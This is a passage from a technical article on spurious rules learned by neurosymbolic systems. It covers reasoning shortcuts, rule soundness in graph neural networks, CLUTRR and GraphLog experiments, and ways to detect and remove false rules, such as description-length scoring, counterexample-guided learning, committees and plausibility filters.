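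This leaves very few rules that can be sound. Suppose a network with no negative weights followed the rule "anyone who advises a doctoral student is a professor" on every graph. If Maria advises a doctoral student, the network would have to label her a professor even after we added any number of advisees who aren't doctoral students. As these additions bring the average over her advisees toward zero, the student's label stops affecting the output, so the simpler rule "anyone who advises somebody is a professor" must also be sound.

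Morris and Horrocks prove this for a broad class of rules in which extra facts never cancel a conclusion. When such a network predicts relations between two entities, every sound rule in this class reduces to rules of the form "if these relations hold from X to Y, then so does this one". A chain rule such as "grandson ← son, son" has no relation from X to Y in its body, so it can be sound only for a network that predicts *grandson* for every pair. A chain rule that looks correct is therefore almost never a sound explanation of these networks' answers.

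The simple form makes soundness easy to check. For a rule about a single entity, Morris and Horrocks create an entity with the labels in the rule's body, connect it to one unlabelled neighbour through the relations in the body, and run the network. The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts the rule's head on this small graph. This check resembles the redundancy test for extra rules, but uses the network in place of the ground truth.

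The check also works for a rule with an empty body, which applies to everything. Morris and Horrocks found an average of two such rules per network on LUBM, the university dataset, and 29 on FB237v1, a benchmark based on Freebase. One LUBM rule was that everything is a publication. Publications have no incoming relations in LUBM, so the network receives no messages about them. To recognise them, it has to predict *publication* without any evidence. Its weights can't be negative, so evidence that something is a student or a department can't cancel the prediction.

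These networks classified 91.5% of LUBM's test examples correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. When a network correctly predicts that something is a publication, "everything is a publication" is a sound explanation, but it also shows the user that the network can't distinguish publications from anything else. Another sound rule was that anyone who advises somebody is an associate professor. Morris and Horrocks also found that a network had learned that all graduate students are research assistants, as well as the more sensible rule that all research assistants are graduate students.

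High accuracy also did not guarantee sound rules. On a dataset built with symmetry rules ("if R holds from X to Y, it also holds from Y to X"), networks that averaged messages and had no negative weights reached 100% accuracy but had a mean of only 0.4 sound rules. When the networks added messages instead, all the symmetry rules were sound, so the failure came from the averaging, not from missing information in the data.

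### A network that follows its rule exactly

One can prove that some networks follow the intended rule on graphs of any size. In an experiment separate from the one on CLUTRR's graphs, Mohsenvand trained small networks to determine whether one person in a text is another's ancestor. A language model processed each sentence, such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the network combined the results.

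Each trained network amounts to a finite table of conditions for switching bits on. Mohsenvand checked that the network never answers yes when the two people aren't linked by a chain of parents, and that it answers yes within the allowed number of steps when they are, however long the chain. All 23 networks that had learned their task passed both checks, including three trained on a similar question about age.

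The proofs cover only texts without circular family trees and questions about two different people. Outside these limits, networks that had learned the same task could give different answers. When asked whether someone was their own ancestor, six of the 20 ancestor networks always answered yes, 13 answered yes only if the text mentioned that person, and one always answered no. The claim that the networks compute "ancestor" is therefore exact only if it includes these limits.

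The proofs also assume that the language model has read the sentences correctly. Even a perfect rule gives a wrong answer if the language model labels someone's mother as their child.

### Right rules, wrong symbols

Sometimes a system applies correct rules to symbols that don't mean what their names suggest, and the answers are still right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain it with a self-driving car that has two fixed rules:

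- stop ← pedestrian
- stop ← red light

A neural network classifies the camera image by which of the two conditions hold. Training corrects only the final decision to stop or go. If the network reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, the car still stops, so training doesn't correct the mistake. The displayed explanation is "the car stopped because there was a red light". The rule is true and the car used it, but there was no red light.

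The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose the car may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency with a person in the road, the same network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives towards the person.

In this case the user can infer how the symbols led to the decision, but not that the symbols describe the scene. To find the problem, the user has to compare the reported symbols with the images. Checking the rules can't reveal it because the rules are correct, and checking whether the car stops at the right times won't reveal it as long as every test uses the original rules.

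### When only one meaning fits

We can count the possible shortcuts in the driving example. There are four situations: an empty road, only a red light, only a pedestrian, and both. Suppose the network always outputs the same symbols for the same situation.

To get every decision right, the model must label an empty road correctly, since any other label makes the car stop. It can label each of the other three situations as a red light, a pedestrian or both. This gives $3^3 = 27$ ways to label the images that produce perfect decisions, only one of which is correct.

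Adding emergencies to the training data reduces the number of possible interpretations. Suppose every situation also appears as an emergency, in which the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. The network then has to identify pedestrians correctly. It also has to identify red lights correctly when there is no pedestrian, because the car must stop for them in ordinary traffic. But when there is a pedestrian, the car stops whether or not the network identifies a red light. This leaves two possible outputs for the light in each of the two situations with a pedestrian, so four interpretations remain.

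Restricting the network can remove the last three wrong meanings. If a separate detector receives only the traffic light as input, its output can't depend on whether there is a pedestrian. The detector has to be right when the road is otherwise empty, so it is right in every situation, and only the intended meaning fits.

According to Marconato and colleagues, whether training determines the intended meaning depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss that training minimises. They credit theoretical studies from 2023 to 2025, most recently one by Bortolotti and colleagues, with identifying conditions under which a system provably avoids shortcuts. They also stress that changing the neurosymbolic architecture does not solve the problem by itself. In the driving example, a separate detector worked only because the training data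 already included a red light without a pedestrian.

The driving rules were fixed in advance. If a system learns its rules as well, the meanings of its symbols can change together with the rules. Suppose a program reads family stories and learns that a father's mother is a grandmother. Now swap the symbols *mother* and *father* everywhere in its reading of the stories, and swap them in the bodies of its rules too. The program reads "father's mother" as *mother, father* and applies the rule

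$$\text{grandmother} \leftarrow \text{mother},\ \text{father}$$

The answer is still correct because the rule holds for the program's own symbols, where *mother* stands for a father and *father* for a mother. A user would read the rule as false, since a mother's father is a grandfather. Testing only the final answers can't distinguish this version from one in which the two symbols have their usual meanings. A few labelled examples of who is whose mother would distinguish them.

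### Codes in the CLUTRR stories

In Mohsenvand's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, first read the text of CLUTRR stories. For every two people mentioned near each other, it named their relation or answered "unknown", and gave a probability. The network then combined these relations with a table of rules.

The language model named 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story didn't connect. When the network treated every reading as certain, it answered 34.6% of the test questions correctly. When it used the probabilities to find the most likely derivation, it answered 56.5% correctly.

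Mohsenvand then added a small trainable layer that translated the language model's internal state into relations. The layer first learned to reproduce the model's own readings. After that, training rewarded it only for correct final answers, while the language model and the rule table stayed fixed. The results on stories of two to ten relations, after training on stories of two to four, were:

| | Language model's own reading | Reading trained on the answers |
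|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Correctly named relations | 88.6% | 76.5–79.1% |

(The range for the trained reading includes a second version of the benchmark, where accuracy also rose.) The answers therefore improved while the descriptions of the stories got worse. Mohsenvand found that the layer used as codes the names of relations that no story stated, and that the rule table combined these codes into the right answer. Mohsenvand identifies this as a reasoning shortcut.

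A wrong name can still lead to a correct answer. Suppose a story says that Beth is Anna's daughter and Carl is Beth's brother. If the layer labels *daughter* as *son*, the program applies "son ← son, brother" and correctly concludes that Carl is Anna's son. The rule is true, but the displayed derivation describes Beth as a son.

The network learned its rule table from the language model's imperfect readings, and the table had errors of its own. The six learned tables contained between 74 and 81 rules, and only three included all 62 benchmark rules. The experiment therefore isn't a pure example of correct rules with wrong symbols, and some of the codes may have compensated for missing or extra rules.

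The new rule table that Mohsenvand learned from the trained readings contained 80 to 113 rules, of which 58 to 62 were in the benchmark, so up to about half were extra. A user who saw only this table might blame the rule learner, although the symbols it learned from had already changed meaning.

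## Preventing, finding and removing spurious rules

Most rule learners discard rules that give too many wrong answers. R5, for instance, deletes a rule once its score falls below a threshold. But a spurious rule fits the training data, so its errors may appear only on new inputs. To remove it, a developer has to add something the learner lacked, such as a preference among rule sets that fit equally well, better examples, or knowledge from outside the data.

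### Scoring rule sets by length

One common preference is for short rule sets. A description-length score makes this precise by counting the bits it takes to write down the rules and then correct their mistakes. A simple version is

$$\text{score} = m \log_2 K + e\,(\log_2 n + \log_2 K)$$

Here $K$ is the number of relations, $m$ is the total number of relation names in the rules, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $e$ is the number of examples for which the rules give a wrong answer or no answer. Each correction has to identify an example and give its correct label. The rule set with the lowest score is selected.

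With 20 relations and 1,000 training examples, a two-step chain rule costs 13.0 bits and a correction costs 14.3. Suppose that a GraphLog world has 20 true rules, which answer all the other examples correctly, and the learner considers adding the extra rule r5 ← r8, r18:

| Training data | Score of the 20 true rules | Score with the extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| No example has the path r8, r18 | 259.3 | 272.3 |
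| One example has the path r8, r18 and the label r5 | 273.6 | 272.3 |

In the first row, the extra rule adds 13 bits and corrects nothing, so the learner drops it. In the second row, a single example is enough to keep the rule, even if that example's label was a random mistake. Penalizing rules more heavily would require more evidence to keep them, but it would also remove any true rule that only one example supports.

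Preferring shorter rule sets can favor a spurious rule even when every training label is correct. In the NoRA benchmark, parents live where their underage children live. If all the children in the training data are underage, the spurious rule "a parent lives where their child lives" fits the data without error. It contains three relation names and scores 13.0 bits. The correct rule also requires the child to be underage, which raises its score to 17.3 bits, so the spurious rule has the better score. One example of an adult child who has moved away would reverse the result, because the shorter rule would then need a correction and score 27.3 bits.

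This score can't separate rival rule sets that are equally long and derive the same facts. In the three-fact example from Tiwari and colleagues, one solution is "B ← A" and "C ← A", and another is "B ← A" and "C ← B". Both have two rules and derive the same facts from A.

### Whether language models choose simple rules

Language models can also propose rules, and they might have learned to prefer simple ones. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested this with questions about classes that have invented names, such as "wumpus", so that the model can't answer from memory. Each question describes a hierarchy of classes with their members and properties, but leaves out some of the statements. It then lists observations that follow from the missing statements, and the model has to propose hypotheses that explain them.

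Sun and Saparov count an answer as weakly correct if it explains every observation, and as strongly correct if it matches the missing statements exactly. They also give each weakly correct answer a quality score:

$$q = \frac{\text{average number of uses per proposed hypothesis}}{\text{average number of uses per missing statement}}$$

A "use" is one appearance in the derivation of an observation. In the paper's example, which has real animals for clarity, the missing statements are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each has three uses. Suppose a model replaces the statement about rodents with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, for an average of 2, so $q = 2/3$.

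The hypotheses that lower this score are redundant, since they follow from the missing statements and the hierarchy. A spurious hypothesis can still get the highest score. Suppose the hierarchy places mammals under animals, and the model proposes that all animals are hairy. If no observation mentions a hairless animal, this hypothesis also has three uses, the score is 1, and only strong accuracy would reveal the mistake.

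Every model in the main comparison scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy when one statement was missing and the hierarchy had the lowest height. When several statements were missing, adding one level to the hierarchy reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for all of these models except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At the greatest height, the models explained all the observations in at least 20% of cases but rarely found the exact statements. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better, but were also more likely to find a working explanation than the simplest one.

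Some of the mistakes were spurious rules in the strict sense, such as "all mammals are cats" in place of "all cats are mammals". In other cases the models repeated the observations as hypotheses. Showing a model eight solved questions of similar difficulty helped with the taller hierarchies, but showing it eight easy ones made no significant difference. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on such questions raised its strong accuracy by 1.5 to 11 percentage points.

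Other systems use a symbolic learner to choose the rules. Mohsenvand describes one for CLUTRR that uses inductive logic programming to learn rules from a language model's written reasoning, then repairs the reasoning steps that break those rules. On stories with eight to ten relations, it answered 62% correctly with a 4-billion-parameter model and 75% with GPT-5.4. Its developers check the learned rules against the benchmark's list and add any that are missing. This check can catch every extra rule, but only when the ground truth is already known.

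A language model used for its background knowledge may also build hypotheses from notions that don't correspond to anything measurable. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* raises this objection to systems such as ILP-CoT, a 2025 method that combines a language model with inductive logic programming.

### Examples that separate rival rules

The adult child in the NoRA example was informative because the two rules gave different answers about where the parent lives. More generally, a developer can take two rules that fit the data, find an input on which their outputs differ, and obtain the correct output for it.

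Choosing questions to break a rule can take far fewer examples than random sampling. In the earlier test of "a sister's uncle is my uncle", the rule failed on 5% of the questions. A 95% chance of finding a failure would require 59 random questions, but one question about a half-sister and an uncle from her other parent's side would be enough. However, someone has to think of half-siblings first, and the answer has to come from a reliable source. CLUTRR's generator couldn't provide it, because its rules ignore half-siblings.

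Wang, Sung and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Provably Sound Side Channel Analyses*, automated the search for counterexamples. Their system, GPS, learns rules for detecting leaks in cryptographic software. A chip's power consumption can reveal the secret values it processes, so programs hide these values by combining them with random bits. They do this with XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. GPS learns to classify each variable as uniformly random, independent of the secret, or possibly leaky. It is trained on small programs whose variables are already correctly classified.

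In one case, GPS can learn either of two rules from the same pair of training labels. Both rules say that combining two random values with XOR gives another random value, but they attach different conditions. The first requires that the two values share no random bit, which is correct. The second requires only that they share no secret key, and this rule is spurious. Let $r$ be a random bit, $k$ a secret bit and $b$ a public one. Then $r \oplus k$ and $r \oplus b$ are both random and share no key, but

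$$(r \oplus k) \oplus (r \oplus b) = k \oplus b$$

The random bit has cancelled out, so an attacker who knows $b$ and learns this result can work out $k$.

GPS catches such rules by alternating between a learner and a prover:

1. The learner finds rules that fit the training examples.
2. The prover tries to derive each rule's conclusions from a knowledge base, a collection of rules that experts have already proved.
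3. If this fails, the prover returns a counterexample, which is a combination of program features that the rule wrongly treats as safe.
4. The learner adds the counterexample to its data and starts again.

In the paper's main example, the first set of candidate rules produced five counterexamples. After 11 rounds and 27 counterexamples, the prover had certified every remaining rule. Wang, Sung and colleagues also evaluated GPS on 568 C programs. The learned analyser was as accurate as two analysers written by experts, and on average 300 times faster than one and 900 times faster than the other.

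Every rule that passes this check follows from the knowledge base, so none is spurious relative to it. This suits GPS, which is meant to find faster substitutes for rules that experts already have. A scientist looking for an unknown regularity would need a different check, because the prover would reject true rules that the knowledge base doesn't imply. A false rule could also pass if the knowledge base contained an error.

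### Using disagreement to find missing examples

Mohsenvand tried a method that needs neither a knowledge base nor a person to suggest rival rules. The task was to find the strong components of a graph, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows. For each node, the network had to output the node that a textbook algorithm would use to represent its group.

In most of its errors, the network picked the right group but the wrong entry point as its representative. An entry point is a node that receives an arrow from outside the group. Small training graphs rarely contain groups with several entry points, so a network trained on them has few examples from which to learn how to choose the right one.

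Mohsenvand formed a committee from saved models of three training runs. Starting from training graphs with 16 nodes, a program changed one arrow at a time and kept the graphs for which the models gave different answers. These graphs made up half of a new training set, and the usual graphs made up the other half. A fresh network then trained on this set. For comparison, Mohsenvand also designed graphs by hand with many entry points:

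| Training graphs | Nodes correct, 64-node test | Nodes correct, 128-node test | Groups with at least five entry points entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual graphs | 90.0% | 68.4% | 56% |
| Half chosen by the committee | 97.1% | 80.0% | 88% |
| Designed by hand | 98.2% | 87.4% | 92% |

The committee recovered most of the benefit of the hand-designed graphs on the 64-node test without anyone having to diagnose the problem first. These networks don't output explicit rules, so the experiment measured whether answers improved, not whether particular spurious rules were removed.

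Disagreement within a committee can't reveal an error that all its members share, or one that appears only on larger graphs. A new committee disagreed on 1,087 nodes in 16-node graphs, and Mohsenvand checked these for the main remaining type of error. Only 17 of them showed it, so Mohsenvand didn't run a second round.

For learners that list their rules, a committee may also have to vary the background facts. In the repeated training runs by Tiwari and colleagues, different rules usually had the same consequences, so most runs would give the same answer to every question about the original background facts. Their answers could differ only if those facts were changed.

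### Training with reversed correlations

A developer can also train a model on features that are useful in some examples and misleading in others. The Neural Rule Inducer, the pretrained model from *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, learns from millions of small problems with random rules. The rules concern on/off features of a single example, not relations between entities. Each problem has 24 to 48 examples and 6 to 12 features that the true rule may use. It also has three spurious features, which are on with these probabilities:

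| | When the label is true | When the label is false |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the examples | 30% | 70% |
| Second half of the examples | 70% | 30% |
| All examples | 50% | 50% |

The generator then shuffles the examples, so the model gets no information about which half each one came from. A rule that relies on one of these features helps in one half and hurts equally in the other, so training doesn't consistently reinforce it.

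According to the paper, simple correlation can't distinguish these features from the true ones, but that applies only to true features that are also uncorrelated with the label. Over all the examples, a spurious feature here carries no information about the label, and even a basic learner would usually ignore it. The spurious rules in CLUTRR and the film-editor rule are harder to reject because their correlations hold throughout the training data. Applying the same idea to CLUTRR would require adding families in which those correlations don't hold, such as families with half-siblings.

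The training also includes a penalty meant to make the model select only necessary conditions. For an example with a true label, the program reverses the features that a rule uses and penalises the model if the rule still holds. However, a rule that requires several conditions fails if any of them fails, even an unnecessary one. The penalty therefore checks whether the rule depends on its conditions, but not whether the correct label does. Removing the penalty reduced average accuracy on real datasets from 74.8% to 74.1%, a small change compared with the reported variation of about four percentage points.

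A separate test used distractors, which are features that stay correlated with the label but don't appear in the true rule. With 32 distractors, each on in 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, the model's accuracy was 97.6%. The paper presents this as evidence that the model ignores them. But accuracy alone can't show whether the learned rules contained distractors. If the distractors are otherwise independent, the rule "at least two of these three distractors are on" would be right 97.2% of the time without using any feature from the true rule.

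Rule recovery is a more direct measure, and it fell from 99.5% for the simplest rules to 24.0% for the most complex. Alternative conditions caused most of this drop. The model still recovered 81.7% of rules that required three conditions at once, but only 34.2% of rules with four alternative conditions, any one of which was enough. The model trained with reversed correlations still got many rules wrong, even on artificial problems similar to its training problems.

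### Deleting rules and looking for conflicts

After training, a developer can delete one rule, ask the remaining rules the same questions, and compare the accuracy. The Neural Rule Inducer's rules for a dataset of car ratings show what this can remove. They classify a car as unacceptable in any of three cases:

- It seats two people and has low safety.
- It seats two people and its safety isn't high.
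- It seats two people.

Deleting the first two rules changes nothing, because the third covers every car they cover. But unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a deleted rule was redundant. The rule may be a spurious one that no test example triggered, or a true one for a rare case.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the deleted rule is true, either. In an earlier example, the false rules "niece ← brother, son" and "grandson ← son, niece" together gave the right answer for the path *son, brother, son*. Deleting either one would lose that answer, so a developer using this test would keep both. The developer also has to repeat the test after each deletion, because a true rule and a spurious rule may separately lead to the same answer. The answer then survives if either rule is deleted, but not if both are.

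Deleting a spurious rule is simple in R5 because its rule table produces the answers. If the rules are extracted from a network in a separate step, deleting one from the list doesn't change the network. The developer would need a model modified so that the extracted rules match its predictions exactly, and could then run the rules instead of the model.

Another check looks for paths that produce two different relations. With a table like R5's, a program can take every sequence of three relations, merge it once from the left and once from the right, and list the cases where both orders give an answer but the answers differ. For 20 relations there are only 8,000 sequences. If the table had an entry for every pair, agreement on all these sequences would guarantee agreement on longer paths too, because regrouping three neighbours at a time can turn any merge order into any other. Real tables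 have blanks, so longer paths need a separate search.

This search needs no labelled examples, but a conflict doesn't show which rule is faulty. If the two relations can both hold, there may be no faulty rule. Even GraphLog's ground-truth rules produce a conflict, since the sequence r15, r8, r4 reduces to either r17 or r18.

A spurious rule can also make a table more consistent. With CLUTRR's list, only one of the two merge orders for *son, brother, son* gives an answer. Adding the spurious rule "grandson ← son, nephew" makes both orders give *grandson*, so a developer who judged rules by consistency alone would count this in the rule's favour.

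A third check is to test the rules on longer chains. The failure in Mohsenvand's CLUTRR experiment did not show up on short validation stories, so a developer should set aside one set of long examples for choosing between designs and a separate set for the final test. If a spurious rule causes errors on 2% of long chains, testing 149 randomly chosen long chains gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

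Even then, spurious rules may have little effect on the overall score. In its best run, one of Mohsenvand's earlier designs scored nearly as well as the final one, although about half its rules were extra. Long chains also can't expose the NoRA rule about where parents live unless they include adult children.

### Filtering rules by plausibility

When relations have meaningful names, a language model can judge whether a rule is plausible. Khojasteh and colleagues built such a filter to remove rules like the one about film editors. The filter turns each rule into a pair of sentences, with the body as the premise and the head as the hypothesis. A natural language inference model, trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, then scores the pair. The filter removes every rule that scores below a threshold.

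For the film-editor rule, the premise would be roughly "Ana edited the film, and Ben is Ana's sibling", and the hypothesis "Ben produced the film". A good inference model should classify the premise as neither implying nor contradicting the hypothesis. The rule's high confidence in Freebase doesn't affect this classification, so the filter can catch false rules that counting would keep.

Khojasteh and colleagues report that their complete system predicts missing facts better and gives more reliable explanations than earlier systems. The system combines the filtered rules with a neural model, so we can't infer from its better predictions how many of the discarded rules were false.

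The filter also depends on how well the inference model handles word meanings and world knowledge. Khojasteh and colleagues cite work showing that such models did poorly on a test of both. A rule that is usually true, such as "a sister's uncle is my uncle", could easily pass the filter because half-siblings are an uncommon exception.

Conversely, a true rule may sound wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress or excess acid. A filter trained on medical texts from that time would probably have rejected a rule linking ulcers to a bacterial infection, even though it would have been a valuable discovery. A developer who wants to find new patterns should send implausible rules to an expert or test them on new data before deleting them.

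The filter can also remove rules that a benchmark counts as correct. For example, a good inference model should reject CLUTRR's rule that the grandmother of a person's child is that person's mother. The method can't be applied to GraphLog because the relation names there are meaningless.
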